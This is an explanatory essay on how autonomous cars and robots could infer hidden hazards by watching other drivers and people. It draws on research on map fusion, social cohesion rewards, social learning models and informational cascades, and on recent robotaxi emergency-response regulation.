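When the car can see several drivers, it has to combine their maps. Itkina and colleagues do this with evidential theory, which distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. For each hidden cell, a driver's map divides 95% of the belief between "occupied" and "free" and leaves 5% undecided. A standard formula, Dempster's rule, then combines the maps. If each driver's movements make a cell 70% likely to be occupied, combining two drivers raises the probability to 82%, and combining four raises it to 95%. If one driver's figure is 70% and another's is 30%, the result is 50%.

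Itkina and colleagues compared their model with the method of Afolabi and colleagues, which they extended to several drivers. They also tried averaging the drivers' maps. The table gives the percentage of hidden cells each method classified correctly.

| Method | All hidden cells | Occupied cells | Free cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues, extended | 68.2 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| Itkina and colleagues, Dempster's rule | 72.2 | 66.0 | 72.2 |
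| Itkina and colleagues, averaging | 72.1 | 69.3 | 72.1 |

The new model did better overall, but only because most hidden cells are free. It missed a third of the occupied cells, twice as many as the older method, which tended to label cells occupied. A cautious engineer might still prefer the older method, because a false alarm about a free cell only makes a car wait, while a miss can cause a crash. The new model was better at capturing the general layout of the hidden area, and it ran fast enough to use in a moving car.

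Averaging did about as well as Dempster's rule, although averaging four drivers' estimates of 70% still gives 70%. In one test scene, four drivers had stopped while a hidden car passed, some of them waiting behind others. The combined map correctly showed that the hidden area was occupied. But a driver waiting behind a stopped car has to stop whether or not the hidden area is occupied, so counting that driver's stop as separate evidence can make the AI too confident.

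In another scene, a car waiting to turn left blocked the view of oncoming traffic. When that car began to turn, the model inferred that the oncoming lane was free, which suggested that the driverless car might also go. Inferring that it is safe to go needs more care than inferring that a stopped driver has seen a danger. The gap the first car used may have closed by the time a second car moves, and the first driver may have taken a risk.

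### Better maps, same blind spots

More recent models process the whole scene at once instead of making a separate map for each driver. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) improves on one of these, SceneInformer (2024). SceneInformer places points 1.5 metres apart across the hidden area and estimates whether there is a road user at each. Its training gave occupied points fifty times as much weight as empty ones, so it learned to mark whole clusters of points, which made it less likely to miss a car. At the settings that made it good at finding hidden road users, fewer than two in a hundred of the points it marked were occupied, so a car that braked for all of them would hardly move.

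Rothenhäusler and colleagues changed the training so that each real road user matches only one predicted point and any extra points count as errors. They scored the models with a correlation where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting predictions within two metres as correct. When every nearby road user blocked the view, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.28, a clear improvement but still a weak correlation. In one of their two example scenes, both models missed a car that had never been in view.

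The models also receive the road layout and can estimate where a car has gone since it disappeared from view, so their scores don't show how much other drivers' reactions contributed.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) gives an example of a driverless car reasoning about another driver's motives. The driverless car is waiting at a side road, where a building hides part of the main road. A car on the main road stops for a long time, though its driver doesn't seem to want to turn. The driverless car infers that a hidden vehicle must be blocking the stopped car, since that is the only rational reason to stop, and uses the gap to turn left.

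The AI can reach the wrong conclusion if its list of possible reasons omits the real one. Suppose the driver had stopped to let a child cross. If the list didn't include children, the AI would still choose "a hidden vehicle" as the best explanation, and turning into the gap would be dangerous.

### Following without knowing why

Landolfi and Dragan thought that no list of causes would be complete. The main example in their 2018 paper, *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, is an ambulance. A car that doesn't know the rule about making way for ambulances will see the other drivers move into the right-hand lane, but has no hypothesis to explain why. They proposed that the car should move over anyway. They call such a car socially cohesive, and their algorithm has to decide which cars to follow, in what respect and how closely.

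The car chooses its movements to maximise a reward, a score that rises when it keeps to its lane and falls when it gets too close to other cars. Several times a second, it plans a short series of movements, makes the first one and plans again. Landolfi and Dragan added a penalty for driving differently from other cars when those cars are driving alike.

The car first describes how each of the others moves from one moment to the next, for example how far it travels, how far it shifts sideways and how much it turns. Landolfi and Dragan call these measurements social features. The car then calculates each feature's mean and variance in three groups: cars that have passed through its own current position, cars now in its lane, and all cars now nearby. The variance measures how much the cars in the group differ. The new reward is

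driving reward − β × the sum, over all features and groups, of (distance from the group's mean ÷ the group's variance)

where β sets how much the car cares about matching the others. Dividing by the variance makes the car follow what a group does consistently and more or less ignore the rest.

The table shows how strong the effect is in an example where three cars ahead of a driverless car shift sideways. Shifts are measured on a scale where 1 is the largest expected, and the driverless car plans to go straight, a shift of 0. In every row, the mean shift of the three cars is 0.5 and β is 1.

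| Shifts of the three cars | Variance | Penalty for going straight on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.0004 | 1,250 |

The driverless car is equally far from the average in every row, but the penalty is 400 times larger in the last row than in the first.

### Three good outcomes and a wrong exit

Landolfi and Dragan compared the cohesive car with an ordinary one in a simple driving simulator. In the first scenario, a stalled car blocks the lane and neither car's sensors detect it. The other drivers all swerve around it. The ordinary car crashes into the stalled car, while the cohesive car swerves where the other drivers did. Following the other drivers in this way would also help with a patch of ice or a closed lane.

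In the ambulance scenario, the cohesive car moves to the right with everyone else, while the ordinary car stays in the way. In another scenario, all the other cars drive slightly above the speed limit. The cohesive car speeds up too, but not quite to their speed, because its driving reward still favours the limit. The ordinary car keeps to the limit and may hold up traffic. Landolfi and Dragan count the extra speed as a benefit, but whether a car should match speeding traffic is a separate question.

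In the last scenario, the algorithm fails. The cohesive car is meant to stay on a highway, but it takes an exit because the three cars ahead of it all do. Landolfi and Dragan acknowledge that other cars will sometimes do the same thing by coincidence and mislead the algorithm.

In other tests, the car did not follow everything the other drivers did. When they moved erratically, it drove almost exactly like the ordinary car. When they all drove at the same speed but in different directions, it matched their speed and ignored their steering.

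The final test added random noise to the other cars' paths in the stalled-car scenario. The cohesive car still swerved in time at two lower levels of noise. At the highest level, the paths varied so much that it did not swerve, and it crashed. This is the most worrying of the results, because real drivers avoiding an obstacle at the last moment are unlikely to swerve neatly.

### What passengers thought

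Landolfi and Dragan asked people in two studies which car they would prefer. The statistics imply only twelve participants in each. In the first study, participants watched videos of both cars in all four scenarios. They rated the cohesive car as safer and less frustrating, and were more willing to share the road with it. Most preferred it. Landolfi and Dragan suspected that the crash accounted for these results, so they left the stalled car out of the second study.

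Without the crash, the difference in perceived safety shrank, but 83% of participants still preferred to ride in the cohesive car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. One participant wanted to ride in the ordinary car but share the road with the cohesive one. Several called the cohesive car "predictable" or "considerate", and few dwelt on the wrong exit.

The studies show that some people will accept a detour in exchange for more considerate driving. They provide little evidence about whether the car is worth having, because that depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake. Drivers take exits far more often than they encounter stalled cars that sensors cannot detect, but the videos showed each situation once. A wrong exit is also a mild mistake, and the participants might have answered differently if the cohesive car had followed three others through a red light.

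### Agreement is not evidence

Landolfi and Dragan's formula has no term for how often people normally take an action, so an everyday turn and an emergency manoeuvre count equally if the drivers are equally consistent. If half of all drivers normally leave at a particular exit, three drivers in a row leaving there is as weak a sign of a hidden hazard as three swerves around a double-parked van.

The variance can also be high when the evidence is strong. Suppose four cars meet an obstacle in the middle of a wide road, and two pass it on the left and two on the right. Their sideways shifts are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0, so the cohesion penalty weakly pulls the AI's car straight toward the obstacle, even though four independent swerves, in either direction, are strong evidence of a hazard.

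The variance also doesn't account for whether drivers acted independently. Four drivers who each see a patch of oil will probably steer around it at slightly different moments. If only the first saw something and the others followed closely, their paths may be more alike. The variance may then fall and the penalty may rise, even though their paths provide less evidence. Cars that run the same software could be the worst case, since they might make the same mistake in almost the same way.

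The formula also gives thirty cars about the same weight as three that agree to the same degree, although thirty independent drivers would be far better evidence. For a single car, the variance is zero or undefined, depending on how it is calculated.

Another problem is that the penalty grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. If the three cars in the table had shifted by 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501, the penalty for going straight would be 500,000. Avoiding a collision is part of the same sum, so a large enough penalty could outweigh it.

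Landolfi and Dragan set β to 1 by hand to make the car's behaviour visibly different, and left a better choice to future work. A smaller β would not solve the problem, because even at 0.01 the largest of these penalties would be 5,000. Adding a constant to the variance would work better. With 0.01 added, the penalties in the table would be 2.9, 25 and 48, and the penalty for that shift could never exceed 50, however strong the agreement. A real car would also need to treat collision avoidance as a limit that no amount of agreement could override.

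These faults are serious, but some are easy to repair. Following also has an advantage that a better formula for inferring causes can't match, because it can work even when the real cause isn't one the AI considers. For example, a car might consider only two possibilities, an obstacle in the left lane or a clear road. When an ambulance comes up from behind and everyone moves right, the car wrongly infers that there is an obstacle and moves right too. It then detects that the left lane is clear and pulls back in front of the ambulance. The cohesive car stays on the right for as long as the others do.

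Designers could add "some other cause" to the car's list of hypotheses. This hypothesis becomes more probable when the other drivers' behaviour doesn't fit any known cause, but it doesn't imply a particular response. Cautiously copying the other drivers may then be the best option left, particularly if that only means slowing down. A car could therefore try to infer the cause first, and copy the others only when no known cause fits and copying them would do little harm if they were wrong.

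### Learning from traffic before the journey

Recent work on following has mostly moved the copying from live driving to training. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) trains a driving system on the paths of both a recording car and the vehicles around it. This gives the system many more examples, and engineers can test what it has learned before anyone rides in it. But the method assumes that every selected vehicle sets a useful example, and it does not yet filter out unsafe drivers.

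*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to adapt a self-driving car to a place where people drive differently. The method separates general driving skill from local habits, then adjusts the habits using a small amount of local data. This suits lasting customs, such as who usually gives way at a narrow bridge, but it can't help with a patch of oil that appeared ten minutes ago.

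The experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted cars to adapt to local driving customs, but not to unsafe ones. One argued that a car should obey the rules at a roundabout even where human drivers routinely ignore them. A system trained on local traffic would learn both safe and unsafe customs unless someone separated them.

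### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Emergency scenes are the hardest test of these ideas, because normal traffic rules are suspended and the human drivers nearby usually know what to do. On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote an open letter to developers of driverless cars describing "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers over the previous months (NHTSA, 2026). Driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

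The letter says developers cannot treat emergencies as rare exceptions to deal with later. It calls the inability to detect and respond to emergencies a "functional insufficiency", tells developers to put their resources into fixing it, and announces meetings with them before the end of the month. NHTSA can also take enforcement action. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, adds that the agency has begun drafting its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017.

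Flares, smoke and flashing lights are direct signs of an emergency, and a car that misses them has a problem with its perception or planning. Watching other drivers would not fix that problem, but it could help the car respond anyway. If a car fails to recognise a flare but notices that every driver ahead has slowed and moved left, it still has a reason to slow down.

A driverless car that is unsure what to do usually slows down, pulls over or stops. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases where stopping made matters worse. After a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers moved it by hand. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of one neighbourhood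 and blocked traffic.

Tandon and colleagues argue that the fallback of stopping takes no account of gestures, human authority or the unspoken coordination between drivers. Their cases come from news reports, hearings and public records, so they don't show how often stopping goes well. They do show that a car can't avoid deciding whether to follow other drivers by stopping. If everyone else is clearing a lane for an ambulance, a car that stops in that lane has chosen not to follow them, and it blocks the ambulance.

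### Telling cars directly

Officials can also tell driverless cars what to do, so the cars have less to infer. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) summarises rules that the agency adopted on 28 April 2026. Local emergency officials can send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and give them a way to override a car manually.

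The statute behind the rules lets many people send such a message, including emergency dispatchers, police and other emergency workers, according to CounselStack's copy. They can identify the place by street address alone. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the official also decides how long the closure lasts and can extend it. An official is therefore responsible for the closure's place and duration, whereas nobody is responsible when a car has to guess both by watching other drivers.

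Each company must also publish a plan that explains to emergency workers how to get a car out of the road and how to tell whether there are passengers in it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These instructions are for workers who already have a car in their way.

Another California law, SB 1246, deals with cars that stay in the way. From 2028 it requires companies to provide more support from their operators, and cities can fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out on behalf of the cities that supported the bill that companies previously had no duty to send anyone to the scene. Thirty minutes is a long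 time in an emergency, so the fines penalise companies more for failing to remove a car than for the mistake that put it there.

Texas also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency workers. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in Congress to set national standards (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

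An official message is better evidence than a crowd of drivers, because it states what the cars must do and comes from someone with the authority to require it, but somebody has to send it. The officers who improvised the traffic break on Interstate 280 had not been in touch with Waymo, and people who have just arrived at a fire may have more urgent things to do. The two minutes begin only when the company receives the message, and a car going 30 miles an hour travels a mile in that time. Nobody will send a message about a patch of oil until someone has noticed and reported it, and by then dozens of drivers may have swerved around it.

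Messages and reactions work best together. Suppose a company learns that there is a fire within a few blocks, and its cars raise the prior probability of a hazard on those streets from 1% to 50%. With the likelihood ratio of 9 used earlier, a single swerve by the driver ahead makes a hazard 90% likely. With the 1% prior, the same swerve would make it about 8% likely.

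## When does copying others beat relying on one's own information?

A driverless car that swerves because three drivers ahead swerved can avoid oil on the road without detecting it itself. Biologists and anthropologists have studied this kind of copying in animals and people. They call learning from others social learning, and learning directly from the world, for example by trial and error, individual learning. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, illustrates the trade-off between them with rats. A rat that tries strange foods finds out what is safe to eat now, but sometimes swallows poison. A rat that copies an elder's diet is seldom poisoned, but it misses new foods, and the elder's knowledge may be out of date.

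### Rogers's paradox

Rogers showed that copying need not make a population more successful on average, even though it takes less effort than learning individually. He imagined a species whose environment has two possible states, each of which suits a different behaviour. Some members are individual learners, who always find the right behaviour, but the effort reduces their success. The others copy a random member of the previous generation. The more successful type has more offspring, so its share of the population grows.

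Suppose the right behaviour scores 2 points and the wrong one 0, so a guess scores 1 on average. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but lose half a point in doing so, so each scores 1.5. Each generation has a 10% chance of an upheaval, after which the old behaviour is equally likely to be right or wrong.

The first copier does very well. Everyone it might copy learned the right behaviour one generation ago, so it scores 2 unless there has been an upheaval, and 1.9 on average. Copiers therefore multiply. But a copier then becomes more likely to copy another copier, who may have copied a third, and the information gets older at each step. If p is the share of copiers and u is the chance of an upheaval, a copier's average score is

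1 + (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

| Share of copiers | A copier's score | An individual learner's score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 89% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Copiers stop spreading when they make up 89% of the population, because they then do no better than individual learners. Average fitness is then 1.5, the same as before anyone copied. This result became known as Rogers's paradox because it seems to conflict with most people's assumption that culture made humans so successful.

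The table also shows that some copying helps. With 60% copiers the average is 1.67, but copiers still do better than individual learners at that point, so natural selection keeps adding copiers until the gain is gone. A company that runs a fleet of robots could keep the gain by fixing the share of robots that explore for themselves.

An online tutorial, *Model 18*, reproduces the result in a simulation of 10,000 agents in which individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time. Copiers settled at around 80% of the population, and the average score stayed near that of individual learners. When the environment never changed, copiers took over almost completely and the average score rose well above that of individual learners. Copying therefore does best where knowledge stays useful. Rogers suggests that hunting techniques may stay useful for a long time, while the best foods to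 look for may change too quickly for tradition to be a good guide.

Rogers's model assumes that a behaviour's value doesn't depend on how many others adopt it. That assumption fits hazards better than rules, which depend on what people expect of one another.

### Checking what one copies

The copiers in Rogers's model are also unusually uncritical, since they choose whom to copy at random and never check the result. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) describes a learner who copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. It can fail if the environment is highly variable, if copying is very inaccurate, or if copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

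In the example above, a population of critical learners would end every generation with the right behaviour. Their offspring would copy it and find it wrong only 5% of the time, because the chance of an upheaval is 10% and half of upheavals leave the old behaviour right. They would lose the half point for learning only in those cases, so they would average 1.975 if checking were free. Even if each check took away 0.4 points, they would average 1.575 and still do better than individual learners.

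Whether an AI should copy others depends largely on whether it can safely check their judgement. A robot that follows the nurses to a lift soon finds out whether the lift goes to the right floor. But if it sees people avoiding a corridor, it can't safely test their judgement by going in. Staying out won't show it whether the corridor is safe, so a mistaken avoidance can last much longer than a mistaken route. The robot would need another check, such as asking someone or noticing that a member of staff has started using the corridor again.

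Copying the right people could also help. Deffner and McElreath found that adding age groups to a model like Rogers's does not resolve the paradox by itself, but populations can become much better adapted when demographic change filters what people pass on. For example, if people with bad habits die younger, the old will have better habits on average. A hospital has a milder filter if careless workers leave sooner, which would make long-serving staff better people for a robot to copy.

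### When to copy and whom

Researchers call rules for selective copying "social learning strategies". *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that humans and other animals are selective about what, when and whom they copy, and that their choices change with age, experience and circumstances.

One strategy is to copy others when uncertain. For example, seeing another car swerve might raise a self-driving car's estimated probability of a hazard from 50% to 90%, but the same swerve would barely change an estimate that was already 99%.

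Another strategy is to copy others when learning on one's own is risky. A robot should not touch cables to find out which one is live, though it can safely learn which lift is slow by riding in it. Even a robot that is fairly confident in its own judgement should copy when the risk is high, because one mistake could destroy it or hurt somebody.

Other strategies concern whom to copy, such as the majority, older individuals or successful ones. Copying successful people can help, but it is often unclear which of their habits made them successful. A robot that copied a hospital's best porter might learn an efficient route, or it might learn an irrelevant habit, such as stopping at the coffee machine.

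Uncertainty alone is not enough reason to copy others, because they may be uncertain too. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* presents a model in which copying is most useful for tasks of middling difficulty. Learners can master easy tasks alone, and perhaps nobody knows the answer to very hard ones. An AI facing a strange chemical spill should therefore consider whether the people nearby are likely to understand it better than it does.

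*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* counts at least 26 social learning strategies in the literature and argues that ordinary learning from rewards can explain key parts of the list. For example, people who have done well by copying majorities learn to keep doing so. If so, engineers may not need to program each strategy into an AI. But an AI that learned to trust majorities in situations where they were usually right might also trust them where they are usually wrong.

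### Copying a majority more than its share

Someone who copies one person at random is more likely to copy the majority than the minority, because the majority has more members. In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of culture, described a stronger tendency to copy the majority, called conformist transmission. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) follows them in defining it as "the disproportionately likely adoption of the most common variant". This is narrower than the everyday meaning of conformity, which is going along with a group.

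Suppose 70% of the people in an office building use the left-hand entrance. If each newcomer copies one random person, about 70% of newcomers will use it. If the newcomers are conformists, more than 70% will.

Another tutorial, *Model 5*, sets out Boyd and Richerson's calculation for newcomers who each watch three random people. If all three agree, the newcomer copies them. If they split two to one, the newcomer copies the majority with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity. When D is 0, this is the same as copying one of the three at random. When D is 1, the newcomer always follows the majority. If p is the share of people who now use the left-hand entrance, the share among the newcomers will be

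p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With a p of 70% and a D of 1, the result is 78%. If a second group of newcomers watches only the first group, a third watches only the second, and so on, the share rises to 88%, 96% and then 99.5%. In four rounds a moderate preference has become almost unanimous, although nobody has learned anything more about the entrances. If the share had started at 30%, it would have fallen to 0.5%, also in four rounds, even if the left-hand entrance were better.

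Conformity can be sensible because a majority can be more reliable than any one of its members. If three people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 78% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance, the majority is right just 22% of the time. And in an informational cascade, people rationally copy those before them and ignore their own information, so a large majority may be no more reliable than its first few members.

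In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) simulated environments that varied in both time and place, and found that natural selection favoured conformity under a broad range of conditions. They were testing an objection from the anthropologist John Tooby, who argued that the best behaviour is rare after a sudden change, so conformists would reject it. But their simulated agents also learned from the environment after copying, which gave a new behaviour a way to become common. An AI that only followed majorities would lack this correction, and might keep avoiding an entrance long after workers had repaired it.

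### A tournament of strategies

Mathematical models can compare only a few simple strategies at once. In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell and his colleagues describe a computer tournament they organised to compare many more. They offered a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries.

Each entry was a strategy for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. A few of these paid well and most paid poorly, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could do one of three things:

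- Innovate: try a new behaviour at random and learn exactly what it paid.
- Observe: watch one or more other agents, and learn with some error what they were doing and what it paid.
- Exploit: use a behaviour that it already knew. Only this move earned anything.

Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, then the best ten competed all together under varied conditions.

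The strategy that won both stages, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. The organisers had not expected this, because observing took as long as innovating and was less reliable. In the first stage, 53% of observations taught the agent nothing new, usually because it already knew the behaviour. Yet when the organisers changed discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last. The changed version could establish itself against the original only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

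Copying worked well because the agents being copied had already discarded their worse options. Suppose the average behaviour has a payoff of 10. With the kind of payoffs used in the tournament, the better of two random behaviours would average 15, and the best of five would average 23. An innovator gets a random behaviour, whereas an observer sees one that somebody has chosen over others. When Rendell and his colleagues removed this advantage, copying did poorly.

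The successful strategies also spent little time learning, and learned mostly when payoffs fell, a sign that the world had changed. The top two trusted old information less than new. If a behaviour paid w when the agent last learned about it, i rounds ago, they estimated its present payoff as

w(1 − c)^i + m(1 − (1 − c)^i)

where c is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in a round and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 20, the average is 5 and the chance of change is 5%. The estimate falls to 14 after 10 rounds and to about 6 after 50. An AI could discount what it has seen people do in the same way. If everyone avoided a staircase this morning, that is weaker evidence of a danger this evening.

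However, the strategies that did best in the tournament tended to earn less when every agent used the same one. Pure copiers could not keep their earnings high unless others discovered new behaviours or their own copying errors happened to produce good ones. A fleet of driverless cars that learned only from one another would have the same problem. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes a related prediction from economics, that people who can watch others explore will explore too little themselves. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

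### How people copy in the laboratory

Morgan and colleagues tested whether people copy selectively and whether they benefit from doing so. Across four experiments, 255 participants, nearly all students, solved puzzles with two possible answers and earned a bonus for doing well.

In the first two experiments, most participants gave an answer, rated their confidence and then saw how a group of 4 to 12 others had answered. One puzzle was to pick the better of two sites for finding apples, and the other was to decide whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. Participants switched to an opposing majority more often when they had been less confident and when the majority was more united. In both experiments, the odds of switching were about twelve times as high when the majority was unanimous as when it was narrowest. Group size had a small effect in the first experiment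 and none in the second.

In the other two experiments, participants chose between studying the problem themselves, which reduced their bonus, and seeing other people's answers for free. They chose to see the answers more often when more people had given them, when the problem was harder and when studying it cost more. With practice, they relied less on the answers of one or three people, but just as much on the answers of five. In the last task, they copied high scorers more than low scorers, especially if they were doing badly themselves.

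These habits generally helped. Confident participants were more often right, so the people who switched were mostly those who needed to, and high scores reflected skill at the task. Conformist transmission in Boyd and Richerson's sense, which means following a majority more than in proportion to its size, was rarer. It occurred only when the group was large, the majority was well over half and participants were unsure of their own answer.

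Otherwise participants favoured their own judgement, perhaps because mistakes had minor consequences and some enjoyed solving the puzzles. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* notes that people in laboratory studies consistently use social information less than they should. An AI trained to imitate human caution about copying might therefore copy too little. But the puzzles suited copying, since every participant wanted the same right answer.

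### How an AI's position differs

The copiers in these models and experiments have much the same senses, goals and bodies as those they copy, but an AI among people often does not.

A delivery robot on its first day in a hospital has good reason to copy the porters, who have tried many routes and abandoned the bad ones. The agents in the tournament benefited from copying for the same reason. But a robot that copies only when uncertain must be able to tell when its own information is unreliable. Morgan and colleagues' participants could use their confidence as a guide because it was related to their accuracy. A robot that is 95% confident in its map of an unfamiliar building, but right only 60% of the time, will often follow the map when it should copy the porters.

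In other cases the AI knows more than the people do. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so people in a room full of it may stay calm until they become ill. They would be just as calm in clean air, so their behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a robot with a gas detector should trust the detector and raise the alarm. An AI may also find better solutions than people do. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports an experiment with 1,155 participants in which the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. People typically miss such strategies because they avoid losses, and a machine that only copied people would miss them too, but people can easily learn them from a machine that has found them.

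Copying is less useful when the people being copied have different goals, even if they know exactly what they are doing. In the tournament, all the agents earned the same payoff from the same behaviour, so one agent's best choice was also good for another. A robot fish copying guppies might not benefit in the same way. In the laboratory, guppies keep taking a long route to food because their shoal does, although a guppy on its own quickly learns the shorter one. The detour may be worth the effort to a guppy because staying with the shoal protects it from predators, but a robot that only had to reach the food would gain nothing from it.

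Even when an AI has the same goal as the people around it, their actions may not suit its body. Suppose people in a building choose the right route 95% of the time, but only 70% of their routes are suitable for a heavy robot on wheels. If a route's suitability is independent of whether it is right, copying gives the robot a good route about 67% of the time. A robot that finds a good route on its own 75% of the time should therefore plan for itself.

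In most models of social learning, learning from others means doing what they do, but an AI can often use what they know and choose a different action. If several adults walk across a frozen pond, a 30-kilogram robot has good evidence that the ice will hold it, but a 200-kilogram robot has learned only that the ice can hold a person, so it should go around.

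## How much is agreement worth when people copy one another?

Each adult who crosses a frozen pond tests the ice, so several crossings are good evidence that it will hold, even if everyone after the first was copying. Swerving doesn't test whether the road is hazardous. If the second and third of the three drivers swerved only because the first did, they would have swerved whether or not there was oil on the road, so their swerves add no evidence. The likelihood ratio of the three swerves is then 9 instead of 729, and the probability of a hazard is about 8% instead of 88%.

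Usually the car behind can't be sure whether the drivers copied. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the second and third would do whatever the first did, the probability of a hazard falls to 41%. If it thinks the chance is one in two, the probability falls to 14%. Even a small chance of copying matters this much because three drivers on a clear road would all swerve only once in a thousand times if they acted independently. They would all swerve once in ten times if two of them copied the first, so copying would cause most of the false alarms.

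### How a cascade starts

In 1992, economists published two models in which sensible people copy one another into a mistake. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants. All of them have a very slight reason to prefer restaurant A, and each also has a private tip. The tips of 99 people favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second diner works out that the first had a tip for A. That cancels her own tip for B, so she follows the slight general preference and goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so her choice gives the third diner no new information, and the same reasoning leads everyone else to A.

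Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch named informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people decide one after another. Each person sees what everyone before them did, but not why, and has a private signal that is right with a fixed probability.

Suppose travellers are leaving an unfamiliar station by one of two long passages, and only the left one leads to the street. Each traveller can see which way the earlier ones went, but not whether they got out. Each also vaguely remembers a map, and these memories are correct 70% of the time.

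The first traveller follows their own memory, having nothing else to go on. The second can infer from the first's choice what the first remembered. If the two memories agree, the second goes the same way. If they disagree, they cancel out, and the second tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two travellers both went left, but the third remembers that the exit is on the right. The first traveller's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, in favour of the left. The second's choice is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss. The second would follow the first with probability 0.85 if left is correct and 0.65 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.31. Together the two choices have a ratio of 3.05. The third traveller's own memory has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, which reduces the total to 1.31. The left passage is still 57% likely to be correct, so the third traveller goes left.

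The fourth traveller knows that the third would have gone left in any case, so the third's choice adds no evidence. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also goes left, as does everyone afterwards. This is called an informational cascade. If the first two travellers had gone different ways, their choices would have cancelled out, and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

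After the first two travellers, there is a 59.5% chance of a cascade to the left, a 19.5% chance of one to the right and a 21% chance of none. The same percentages apply to each later pair until a cascade starts. After ten travellers, fewer than one group in 2,000 still has no cascade. Overall, 75.3% of groups settle on the correct passage and 24.7% on the wrong one.

The figure depends partly on travellers flipping a coin when their evidence is balanced. If these travellers followed their own memory instead, the second traveller's choice would always show what they had remembered, and only 15.5% of cascades would be wrong.

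If a robot arrives after a thousand travellers and sees that they all went left, their agreement gives a likelihood ratio of 3.05, compared with 2.33 for a single traveller. The other 999 travellers raise the robot's chance of finding the street from 70% to 75%.

### What independent judges would achieve

The same travellers could do much better by voting. If each wrote down which passage to take before seeing anyone else's choice, the majority in a group of eleven would be right 92% of the time. In a group of 101, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785. It requires judges who are right more often than not and whose mistakes are independent.

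The voters do better than the travellers in the cascade because every voter's memory counts, even though their memories are no better. Once the cascade begins, each new traveller's choice no longer depends on their private information, so nobody can learn that information from the choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a case where people can see all the earlier signals as well as the actions. Someone may still go against their own signal, but later people can see it, so enough contrary signals will eventually change what the group chooses.

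The order in which people act matters too. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else may copy at once, and the crowd then has no more information than that one person. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group might decide better if its least informed members acted first. Similarly, many military courts have the lowest-ranking officer vote first so that junior officers don't simply follow their seniors.

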